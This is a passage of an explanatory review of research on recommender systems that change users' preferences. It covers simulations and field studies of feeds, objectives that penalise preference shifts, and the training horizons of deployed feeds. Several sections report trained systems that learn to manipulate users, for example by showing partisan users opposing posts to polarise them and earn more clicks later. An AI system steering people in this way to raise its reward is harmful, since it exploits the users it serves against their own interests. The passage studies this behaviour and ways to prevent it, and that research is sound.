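To find out whether training would discover the path through opinions, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulated world. The system makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 for every click. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click at the end counts for almost as much as one at the start. There are five types of user, with these initial chances of clicking:

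| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Users change in only one way. When left-wing users see a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on *left-wing* posts rises by a random factor, up to a maximum of 0.75. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users, while centrists don't change. The rule simplifies research findings that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarized.

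Suppose the average increase is 10%. With a strong left user, a system that shows only left-wing posts would get an average of 12 clicks. If it starts with seven right-wing posts, it loses about two clicks, but the user is then at the ceiling and will click on three quarters of the remaining 23 posts if they are all left-wing, for a total of about 18 clicks.

The system observes only how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user has clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with basic Q-learning instead of the deep neural networks common in industry, because basic Q-learning provably approaches the best policy. A neural network might have settled on a harmless policy even when a manipulative one yielded more reward.

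The learned policy treated left-wing users in three phases. For most of the first quarter of a session, it showed them centrist and left-wing posts, and their responses revealed what type of user they were. In the second quarter, it mainly showed them right-wing posts, even though they seldom clicked on them. In the second half, it mostly showed them left-wing posts, which they were now more likely to click on. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right reversed. The same phases appeared with new users whose preferences were more extreme than any in training.

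The centrist was the exception, because the policy showed this user what they already liked. Kasirzadeh and Evans don't report training a second system in a world where posts have no effect on people, although their definition of exploiting user tampering requires that comparison. The centrist partly substitutes for it, because posts have no effect on this user and the policy makes no sacrifice. The early right-wing posts are also hard to explain as experiments, since the policy had already identified the kind of user. These results are good evidence that training selected the behavior for its effect on users, but not evidence of planning, because Q-learning stores the values of actions without building a model of how posts change people.

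Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of a session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned about as many clicks. They find this alarming, because training kept settling on the manipulative policy even though a milder one would have done nearly as well. But the result also supports Freitas-Groff's doubt about the size of the incentive. Even in a world where steering works reliably, learning to do it brought little advantage over a rough rule of thumb. (The rule isn't entirely harmless either, since about three of its ten random posts come from the side a partisan user opposes.)

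### Judging a feed by its users' earlier tastes

A simulation can show that users have changed, but someone still has to decide which changes are bad. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure such changes before a company deploys a system.

The simulated users have tastes that lie on a circle, and they value an item more the closer it is to their taste. They anticipate what the feed will offer and adopt tastes that will be easier to satisfy, while trying not to lose too much as judged by their current tastes. Users in two regions of the circle also choose more consistently, so it is possible to get more engagement from them. This matches Russell's idea that predictable people are worth more to a platform.

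The researchers trained one system to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize engagement over a whole session. They then judged the items users chose by the users' tastes at the time, by their tastes at the start, and by the tastes they would have had after a session with a random recommender. They call the last two "safe shifts" because they consider those tastes reasonably trustworthy standards of comparison.

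| Training | Engagement | By initial tastes | By tastes under a random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement by 31% over myopic training, but the recommended items had slightly negative value when judged by users' original preferences. Long-horizon training also moved nearly all users' tastes to one part of the circle. Myopic training pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

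The last two rows show the results when Carroll and colleagues added both safe-shift scores to the training objective. The long-horizon system's total rose from 6.33 to 16.05, as expected, since the penalized system was trained to maximize that total. The fall in engagement, from 7.49 to 5.28, is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call it slight, but it is about 30% and leaves engagement below that of the ordinary myopic system. A company that cared about engagement would have little reason to accept that loss unless someone required it.

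A real platform can't observe users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate them from records of what simulated users had been shown and what they had chosen. A fixed formula turns the network's estimate of a user's current tastes into a prediction of the next choice, and the network is trained by comparing these predictions with the actual choices. Engineers can then use it to forecast how users' tastes would change under a system they haven't deployed. In these tests, its estimates were almost as good as those of a method that was given the true rules for how tastes changed.

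The forecasts were less reliable for the unpenalized long-horizon system. The network estimated that the system's recommendations would score 1.28 by users' initial tastes and 2.05 by the tastes they would have had under a random feed, but the true scores were −0.08 and −1.09. The estimates still ranked this system below the penalized one, so they could have helped a company choose between the two. But they would have misled a company that wanted to know whether its users would be better off by their own earlier standards.

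Neither standard of comparison is reliable in every case. Judging a feed by people's initial tastes penalizes any change in those tastes, including changes people would welcome. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare users with how those users would have developed with access to all content and full control over their own tastes. Nobody can observe such people, so the researchers use a random recommender to approximate this "natural" development.

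A random feed changes people too. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated world, it would show partisan users about ten opposing posts per session, enough to bring a strong left user to the ceiling if each post had the 10% effect assumed earlier. A measure based on a random feed would then miss the polarization it was meant to detect. It might also wrongly give a low score to a system that introduced someone to a subject they came to love, because random posts would never have done so.

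### Worlds in which manipulation pays

The main objection to both simulations is that their makers built them to reward manipulation. Carroll and colleagues concede that they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting will have this property. Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise say they aimed to create an environment where user tampering could be tested. They add that their simulation is highly abstract, with short sessions and users who change only because of the feed.

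The simulations therefore assume premises 1 and 2, that feeds change people and that some of these changes raise the system's score. They test premise 3, that training can find and reinforce such changes, and the evidence for it is convincing because ordinary methods produced the strategy from clicks alone. But the search was easy, with only five types of user and three sources, and the system could be trained by trial and error on simulated users without annoying real ones.

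The result in the opening example depends heavily on the assumed rule. If each showing of B added 0.005 to the chance of a click instead of 0.05, B would take 81 showings to break even, and over 30 showings it would earn about 11 clicks, compared with 15 for A. A system that looked 30 steps ahead would then show A, as a myopic one would.

But a longer horizon can make up for a weaker effect. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* for a simple model in which a person has two states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the system can get more reward per step in the second state than in the first, then influencing the person is the best policy over any sufficiently long horizon. The weak version of item B fits this pattern, because its click rate eventually reaches 0.8 and stays there. The theorem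 is less informative about a platform whose users forget, get bored or leave.

### Training without credit for changing people

The simplest remedy is to keep training myopic, and it works for items A and B. But Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper describes three effects of a longer horizon, two of which can encourage influence. Training can discover slower forms of influence, and influence has more time to make up for any reward lost in exerting it. The third effect is that delayed harms also count, so a longer horizon can discourage clickbait, which erodes users' trust in a feed. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

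Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a compromise that combines several models. Reinforcement learning would serve the interests of other parties, such as creators or society at large, while the model that represents the user would not use it. They haven't tested whether planning on behalf of creators would itself lead a system to change users.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to keep the benefits of planning and remove only the path through the user's opinions. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy for a system to do harm by influencing it on purpose. Political beliefs are one of their examples. Training then scores each action a as

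E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where Z_ā is the delicate part as it would have been if the system had taken a default action ā. The action still gets credit for its other effects.

With A as the default, this calculation keeps the user's chance of clicking on B at 0.3. Thirty showings of B then count as 9 clicks instead of 21.25, so the system shows A. If a friend gets the user interested in B and the chance rises to 0.6, the system can start from the new figure and show B.

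Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the same behavior with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, which runs beside a river. A standard agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short path, while an agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long way round. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the second agent also takes the short path. Similarly, a feed trained this way would have no incentive to make anyone extreme, but it would still serve extreme posts to people who had become extreme, even if the feed had accidentally made them so.

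They tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, since a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. When the outer loop chose which networks to copy, it scored them as if users' interests had not responded to the site. The interests stayed fixed in one version, developed as they would under a random feed in another, and followed a simple rule in a third. All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests without noticeably reducing accuracy. This gives some support to Krueger and colleagues' view that their outer loop had been rewarding networks for changing users, which the original experiment left in doubt. Context swapping reduced drift at first but eventually increased it.

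The drift didn't stop, though, because users on this site become more interested in whatever it shows them. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster by repeating the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that a system is unlikely to do harm there without an incentive to. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. But they also describe a case where this fails, because the posts someone finds most interesting also radicalize them. In 2021, reallyeli gave this same, simpler explanation. A path-specific objective doesn't prevent it, because the system still chooses those posts for the clicks they get today.

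The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Engineers would need to know which parts of the world affect which others and to observe users' beliefs at least partly. No experiment can measure the quantity the training is supposed to maximize, except for effects within a single step. For example, nobody can observe how a user who has seen a month of posts would respond with the opinions they would have had without those posts. Engineers would therefore have to rely on a simulator or on further assumptions about how people work.

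### Which of a person's preferences should count

Each of these remedies needs a standard for judging a system's effects on someone whose own standards are changing. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, which Russell also co-authored, makes the choice of standard explicit. In their model, a person's state of mind at any moment determines how they would rate everything the system does, and the system can affect that state of mind.

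Carroll and colleagues' main example is a man who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if he saw them. He values the first such post at −100, but it changes what he wants, and he values each later one at +100. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur, the total is zero after the second post and positive after the third. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement do roughly this, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time.

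An alternative is to judge everything by his initial preferences, as a frozen model of the user does. That protects him, but it would keep a man who was already a conspiracy theorist that way, even if he later began to have doubts. Relying on initial preferences can also lead a system to change people. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him in that life even though he was unhappy.

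They compare eight objectives, and each either allows influence that people may not want or prevents influence that they would want. Judging the system by a person's final preferences lets it produce whichever preferences are easiest to satisfy. Judging it by the preferences the person would have developed without it rules out improving on that development. Forbidding any departure from that development often leaves the system with nothing to do. Choosing one set of preferences as the right one requires somebody to make that moral judgment for everyone else.

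Their definition of an incentive is broader than the one in *Agent Incentives*. It applies whenever every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently than if the system had done nothing, so it includes side effects. An "incentive for influence" in their sense is therefore only weak evidence for premise 4.

The most cautious of the eight objectives allows a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. A language course might pass if the person would be glad of it both as a beginner and as a fluent speaker. In the conspiracy example, only doing nothing passes, because the man's original self objects to every post his later self would enjoy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no useful policy meets this standard, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

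## Feedback loops that change users without aiming to

A system that plans ahead shows item B from the start to get more clicks later. A myopic system can also end up showing B, even though it ignores later clicks when choosing what to show. Suppose it shows whichever item has the higher current click rate, except in every tenth slot, where it shows B as a trial. Each showing raises B's click rate by 0.05, so five trials raise it from 0.30 to 0.55, above item A's 0.50. The system then shows B in every slot, and B's click rate soon reaches its limit of 0.80.

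A real system has to estimate these rates from clicks, so it would switch to B later. If it used B's average over all past showings, that average would typically be 0.50 after nine trials and 0.525 after ten, and the system would switch after about 100 slots instead of 50. The user still ends up in the same state the planner would have produced. This is drift, meaning change that the loop produces even though nothing in training favors the change itself.

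The two systems behave differently if the user's interest fades between showings. Suppose interest in B falls by 0.01 in every slot that shows something else, but never below 0.30. Each trial raises it to 0.35, and the nine slots before the next trial bring it back to 0.30, so the myopic system never switches. The planner can still reach 0.80 by showing B many times in a row. Occasional trials can therefore start a drift only if the effects of one trial last until the next.

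### Interest that grows with exposure

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) works out when repeated exposure drives a user's interests to extremes. It represents the user's interest in each item as an unbounded number, positive for liking and negative for disliking. An interest is "strongly degenerate" if it moves away from its starting point without limit and never comes back.

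They prove that this is certain to happen under a few conditions. The system must keep showing the item forever, and a single showing can change the interest only by a limited amount. On average, each showing must also raise the interest by at least some fixed amount once it is high enough, and lower it by at least some fixed amount once it is low enough. Interest reinforces itself because a keen user clicks, and clicking makes the user keener.

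Jiang and colleagues also prove a weaker result under much weaker assumptions. If a high interest always has some chance of rising further and a low one some chance of falling further, the interest will eventually pass any level, though it may come back. This applies even to a user who tires of whatever they click on. Such a user keeps returning to indifference, and their interest would move far from it only after an extraordinarily long run of luck. The weaker result is therefore of little use for predicting what happens to users in practice.

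In their simulation, a system shows a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user clicks on an item with a probability of 50% if the interest is 0, 73% if it is 1 and 99% if it is 5. A click changes the interest by up to 0.01, depending on the item, and the lack of a click changes it by the same amount in the other direction. Jiang and colleagues compared five systems:

- The random system picks any five items.
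- The "oracle" knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the five highest.
- Two bandit methods have to learn from clicks.
- The "optimal oracle" ignores current interests and shows the five items whose clicks increase interest the most.

The optimal oracle moved interests away from their starting points fastest by far, followed by the oracle, the bandits and the random system. Under every system except the random one, the feed and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items.

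The ordinary oracle is the clearest case of drift. It is a perfect myopic recommender with no information about how users' interests change, yet it drove those interests to extremes faster than the bandits did. The optimal oracle's lead over it roughly measures how much a system can add to the drift by choosing items for their effect on interests. The measure is rough because the optimal oracle isn't quite a model of steering. Jiang and colleagues describe it as maximizing long-term engagement, but it also kept showing some items that the user came to dislike.

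Small random errors in the oracle sped up the change, because they brought up fast-changing items that it would otherwise have missed, as trials do for item B. Larger errors slowed the change. The most reliable remedy was a steady supply of new items, which lets a system limit how often it shows any one of them. This stopped the extreme drift under the random system and both bandit methods, but neither oracle made use of the new items.

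Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* that this theory leaves out how real recommenders work. It has no systematic rule for choosing items, and it treats a reaction to one item as uninformative about similar ones. Their model uses matrix factorization, a common method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. For a film, one number might measure how much action it contains, and the matching number for the user would measure how much they like action. The system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results to get a score, which it converts into the probability of a like. Training adjusts the user's numbers only to make these predictions more accurate.

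The central assumption is that the true chance of a user liking an item is always somewhat further from 50% than the system predicts. With the user's sensitivity at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, an item with a predicted 62% chance of a like has a true chance of 79%. If the system corrected its prediction to 79%, the true chance would rise to 85%. When the prediction is below 50%, the true chance is always lower than predicted. Each correction therefore moves the true chance further from 50%.

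Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the system's estimate of the user's preferences gets stronger with every step, as long as the items are varied enough. Training could reach equilibrium only if the user had no preferences at all, and the slightest preference would disrupt it. Retraining therefore cannot settle on anything like a performatively stable model.

This conclusion is nearly built into the model's assumptions. Because the model ties people's tastes to the system's latest prediction instead of to their own earlier tastes, no prediction except 50% can be right. The gap between prediction and taste also shrinks quickly as tastes become extreme, and Kalimeris and colleagues leave open how fast preferences grow. But their simulations show how the effect could matter for rare content. Even when only one item in a thousand was "problematic", a user who leaned toward such items got more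 and more of them, with milder items as an intermediate step.

They also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. They selected people who had been shown borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow, in an average of more than 25% of their videos over a week. For about 37,000 of them, the researchers cut the scores of such videos by 90%, while a control group of the same size kept the usual ranking. Over three weeks, the treated group saw less and less of this content compared with the control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

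So Facebook's system had been showing these people more of the content than was good for engagement. A loop that merely drifts could easily do this, but a system good at steering people toward more engagement should not have. The experiment measured only what people saw and how much they interacted, so it doesn't show whether anyone's taste for the videos had grown.

### When almost any recommendation would do

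Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, treat a user's taste as a direction, like a compass needle, and each item as another direction. The user's liking for an item is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. After each showing, the new taste points in the direction of

p + η (p · q) q

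where p is the old taste, q is the item, p · q is the user's liking for it and η sets how easily the user changes. People move toward items they like and away from items they dislike. Psychologists call this biased assimilation.

Suppose an item is 60 degrees from a user's taste, so the user's liking for it starts at 0.50, and η is 0.1. If the system shows only this item, the liking rises to 0.83 after 10 showings and 0.97 after 20. An item only 30 degrees away would start at 0.87 and also end up near 1. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total liking lost by repeating any item the user likes at all is limited, however long the system runs.

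In this world, a system that plans ahead would score barely higher than one that finds a mildly popular item and repeats it. Premise 2, that some changes in users raise the system's score, holds for nearly every item the user likes. But the system is under little pressure to favor one change over another, and how a person changes may depend on what the system happened to show first.

If the system shows each person the item closest to their taste, people with different tastes near the same item all converge on it. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse". With a thousand users and ten items, at most ten tastes would remain. Mode collapse differs from polarization, in which a population splits between two poles, and it can happen when everyone gets the item that suits them best.

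Keeping a user's taste unchanged takes deliberate effort, because even the closest item pulls the user toward it unless it is a perfect match. Dean and Morgenstern propose showing a random mix of items whose pulls cancel out. Two items, one 30 degrees to each side of the user's taste, can hold it roughly in place if people become less easily influenced over time. If the items were 60 degrees to each side, the user would come to like one and dislike the other. The system must also work out the user's initial taste, but asking for reactions already changes it.

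In all these models, exposure strengthens people's preference for what they already like. People also get bored, and Dean and Morgenstern note that boredom creates a feedback loop in the opposite direction. The models are good evidence that prediction and short-sighted ranking can change people's preferences a lot, but whether this happens on a given platform depends on which reaction is stronger there.

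### Four changes that look alike

Users' behavior can also change a good deal while their tastes stay the same. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose preferences never change. Each user picks one new item per round based on its appeal and its place in the list. To be chosen over the item in first place, an item in second place has to seem about 1.7 times as valuable, and one in tenth place 6.3 times.

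The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with an ideal one that knew what each item was worth to each user. They measured the similarity of two users' choices as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number at least one had chosen. When they trained the systems only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained the systems every round on the latest choices, the choices became more alike than under the ideal system, and the gap kept growing without a matching gain for users. Users whose choices converged most also tended to get the least value from them.

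This happens because the systems treat a choice as a sign of taste even when the item's position influenced it. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reduced the problem by reweighting the training data to correct for that influence. A researcher who had only the record of choices might well conclude that the recommenders had given people the same tastes.

At least four different changes can produce similar records. Suppose that 200 of a platform's 1,000 users are keen gardeners who click on 30% of gardening videos, while the others click on 5%. If the platform shows the videos to everyone equally, people click on 10% of them. Clicks on gardening could then increase in any of these ways:

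| Change | What happened | Clicks per gardening video shown | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
| New exposure | The platform shows everyone twice as many gardening videos | 10%, but twice as many clicks | Count what people saw, and where on the page |
| Discovery of an existing taste | The system identifies the gardeners and sends them 60% of the videos | 20% | Show the same videos to a random sample of users before and after |
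| Changed taste | Everyone becomes twice as likely to click | 20% | Give the same people the same choices before and after |
| Changed mix of users | About 667 of the other users leave | 20% | Follow the same people over time |

Only the third row involves a preference shift, and even the check for it isn't conclusive. Someone may click more because they now know that a certain presenter is good, which Freitas-Groff distinguished from a change in preferences. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, the mix of users changed, while Chaney and colleagues' result required only new exposure. In the example of items A and B, the system could also have switched to B by learning about the user without changing them. This would have happened after a few trials if the user had always clicked on B 55% of the time but the system had started with a mistaken estimate of 30%.

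### A campaign to send people to bed

A large field experiment may be an example of such a discovery. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

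The campaign *increased* late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group, so the implied effect on people who saw one because of the campaign is much larger, nearly doubling their late-night use. The average feed on this platform contains about 400 videos a day, and the campaign boosted at most one for each person. After the campaign, the treated group's overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared. Its late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

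Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos and similar content. Because it seldom showed them any, it got little data to correct this. The reminders worked as a forced trial, and the system changed its recommendations based on how people responded. In the researchers' mathematical model, each user's taste is fixed and the platform gets no reward for changing anyone. The platform changes its policy only if the expected immediate gain exceeds the cost of an update, so small errors can persist until something unusual produces enough evidence.

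Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. The system's recommendations shifted toward the kinds of videos that celebrity fans already tended to see, and the shift lasted after the campaign. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking didn't cover, stayed the same, though it should have increased too if the reminder had simply made people fonder of the platform.

Other details fit less well with the idea that the system had mainly discovered a demand for celebrities. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity videos' share of recommendations was only 0.6% higher than in the control group, while the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher. People may also watch different things at night, so staying up later could have changed the mix. Luo and colleagues expected the largest shift among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are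 consistent with this, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance.

Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because it should have led people to repeat their old viewing patterns. But habit would help explain why late-night use stayed higher after the difference in overall use had disappeared. People also became more likely to watch what the system recommended in almost every category. They attribute this to better matching, though they concede they can't fully rule out a general increase in people's willingness to watch. The experiment is strong evidence that a brief change in a feed can have lasting effects, but weaker evidence about whether the system had learned about its users or changed them.

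Neither possibility requires a goal of keeping people awake. The campaign's designers wanted the opposite, and a system that responds to what people watch on a given night could have produced the whole effect. So a lasting increase in use after a change to a feed is, on its own, weak evidence of steering.

### Replies to posts that people object to

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined a feed that seems to work against its users' values. In September and October 2024, they collected the feeds of 715 American X users and asked them about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts, then checked which posts from accounts the users followed were more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

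People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 between a person's values and those in the posts. But their values had a correlation of −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

Replies may explain much of this. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but their replies were less closely matched, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that conflicted with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At the highest weight, replies would make up about two thirds of the weighted total if every other response counted the same as a like. Someone who argues with a post could get more posts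 of the same kind, argue with those too, and give the system further evidence that such posts get replies.

Epstein and colleagues propose this loop but say it still needs a causal test. The data on individual responses are also limited. They cover 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, so the finding about replies seems to rest on about 65 of them.

If the loop exists, immediate replies are enough to drive it. The system may only have identified people who were already inclined to argue, so the loop doesn't require it to make them angrier over time, or even change them at all. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, attributes the problem to platforms treating all engagement as a desire for more of the same, although people sometimes respond because a post has made them angry.

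Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported part of this account in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier wrote that predicted replies had been the largest reason people saw "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke anger. The company then multiplied the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts by 15, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The simpler explanation that reallyeli gave in 2021 predicts this result. However, Bier's post gives no data on whether other provocative posts took its place.

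In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict on the same platform in February 2023, when it was still called Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet without saying which set it came from.

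The engagement-based ranking showed readers more emotional tweets and more tweets hostile to their political opponents. Readers said its political tweets made them feel worse about those opponents, and they didn't prefer these tweets to those in the chronological set. When Milli and colleagues instead ranked the collected tweets by what people said they wanted to see, the selected tweets expressed less anger and hostility, but possibly included more content that agreed with readers' existing views.

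Comparing the two sets of tweets rules out people's choice of accounts as the explanation for the difference, but it can't show whether the ranking had changed anyone's tastes over the preceding months. People's immediate responses could again explain why the ranking chose hostile tweets. The ranking could also change people as a side effect. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes an experiment that found a shift in political opinions.

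Milli and colleagues expected the engagement-based ranking to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their algorithms partly by whether users come back, and people who feel good might be more likely to return. This prediction bears on the idea that a company's own tests act as an outer loop. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Either the tests hadn't selected for pleasant feelings, or unpleasant feelings don't stop people from coming back.

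Neither study tested whether the system passes over the post with the highest predicted score today for a more hostile one that leads to higher scores later, which would suggest steering. Such a test would require the platform's own predictions and some control over the system's training.

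## What deployed systems are trained for, and whether they could learn to steer

No company seems to have published such a test. But engineers at several companies have described what they train their ranking systems to maximize, and those objectives limit what the systems could learn. Training can favor steering only if it counts responses that come after a user has had time to change, and only if the data can be used to determine which recommendations affected those responses.

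### Rewards and horizons

Many large feeds still rank items by predicting how people will respond to them right away. *Learned Ranking Function* reports that Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou combine such predictions in a hand-designed formula and then search for the best weights. X published its ranking code in 2023 and a rebuilt version in January 2026. Both versions add up weighted predictions of likes, replies, reposts and other responses to a post, with negative weights for responses such as blocking the author. The newer version predicts these responses from the user's recent history, using a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Neither formula scores a post on what the user does on later visits.

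Some systems are trained on users' later behavior. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes one that decides whether to send each Facebook notification. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one that picks candidate videos for YouTube, whose engineers then tried a method called SlateQ in the ranking stage. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes one trained at Kuaishou to bring people back to the app sooner.

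| System | Reward | Horizon | What it knows about the user | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook notifications (2018) | Activity and interactions, minus a penalty for each notification sent | Discounted future, length not given | Features of the person and the notification | "Significant", without a figure |
| YouTube candidate videos (2018) | Clicks, watch time and other activity | 4–10 hours | A neural network's running summary of past viewing | 0.85% more watch time |
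| YouTube SlateQ test (2019) | Engagement | A fixed number of days, not disclosed | Past behavior and personal attributes | A significant rise in engagement |
| Kuaishou ranking weights (2023) | Short gaps between visits, plus watch time and interactions | About 20 visits | Profile, usage statistics and the last three requests | App opens up 0.45%, daily users 0.2%, next-day return 0.053% |
| YouTube ranking (2024) | Satisfaction with watched videos | Discounted future, learned from the past few days' records | Predicted responses and context such as demographics | Long-term satisfaction up 0.21% at launch and 0.66% after a better model of clicks |

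Kuaishou's system uses a discount factor of 0.95 per visit. The weights 1, 0.95, 0.95² and so on add up to 20, so its horizon is about 20 visits, or five days for someone who opens the app four times a day.

The gains are about as large as those from ordinary improvements in matching, so a gain of a few tenths of a percent is not evidence of steering. *KuaiFormer* (2024) reports that a better way of retrieving candidates raised watch time by 0.13% to 0.41% in a one-week test on 10% of Kuaishou's users, and calls this one of the company's most significant retrieval experiments of the year.

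Most of the comparisons also don't isolate the effect of a longer horizon. In YouTube's 2018 experiment, both groups' systems used the same reward, and the 0.85% gain came from a correction for showing many videos at once. The SlateQ test is more informative because it kept the network's structure and inputs the same. For three weeks, the engineers replaced the ranking model's forecast of immediate engagement with a forecast of long-term engagement. Engagement rose, so the longer horizon had some benefit.

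This gain could still have come from learning, as when someone discovers a good series. In the simulation the engineers used to develop SlateQ, however, steering was possible. Simulated users tended to become more interested in topics they watched, and some topics had better videos than others, so the system could gain by moving users toward the better topics. The best long-horizon version got about 5% more engagement per session than the myopic one and recommended higher-quality videos.

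Cai and colleagues tested a simple version of their system in a simulator built from Kuaishou's records. Simulated users returned after an average of 2.00 days when the system counted only the next return, and 1.96 days when it also counted later returns.

YouTube's 2024 system can give up a click now for satisfaction later, which is the trade-off that steering often requires. It scores each video by

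[P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave))] × lift

where P(leave) is the chance that the user abandons the page on seeing the video, and lift is how much more satisfaction the system expects if the user clicks instead of leaving. Suppose video A has a 20% chance of a click, a 5% chance of driving the user away and a lift of 1, while video B has a 10% chance of each and a lift of 2. A scores 0.8 and B scores 1.0, so B ranks first although half as many people would click on it. But the lift includes satisfaction with the video itself, so B may just be a better video that fewer people try.

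The systems of 2025 and 2026 haven't moved steadily toward longer horizons. OneRec, a generative recommender that Kuaishou described in 2025, uses reinforcement learning, but its reward is a score that combines predicted responses to each video. The company reported that people spent 0.54% more time in its main app and 1.24% more in a lighter version. *SaFRO* (2026), which covers short-video search, calls retention a better sign of satisfaction than clicks but too coarse, noisy and delayed to train on directly. Its reward is instead an estimate of how well the results satisfied each query, and is zero when the user has to rephrase the search.

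### What a system can learn from old records

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender could try out sequences of posts on imaginary users. Chen and colleagues thought realistic simulation was unworkable for YouTube, so their system learned mostly from records of what earlier systems had shown users.

This makes some kinds of steering hard to discover. Suppose that video A makes people more interested in video B, so that A pays off only if B follows. YouTube's training gives each recorded choice of A the weight

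π(A | s) / β(A | s)

where s is the user's state, π is the probability that the new policy would choose A, and β is the probability that the earlier systems would have. If the new policy would show A twice as often, the record counts double. But the reward in the record is whatever happened next under the *earlier* systems. If they seldom showed B after A, then A gets little credit, even if the new policy would always follow it with B. The weight also ignores the fact that a new policy would change how often users reach each state.

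A fuller correction would also multiply the ratios for all later choices, but the results soon become unstable. If the new policy is twice as likely to make each of ten choices, the record gets a weight of 1,024, and a handful of such records can outweigh all the others. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) does multiply the ratios over several steps. According to the paper, this avoids the extra bias from ignoring changes in how often users reach each state.

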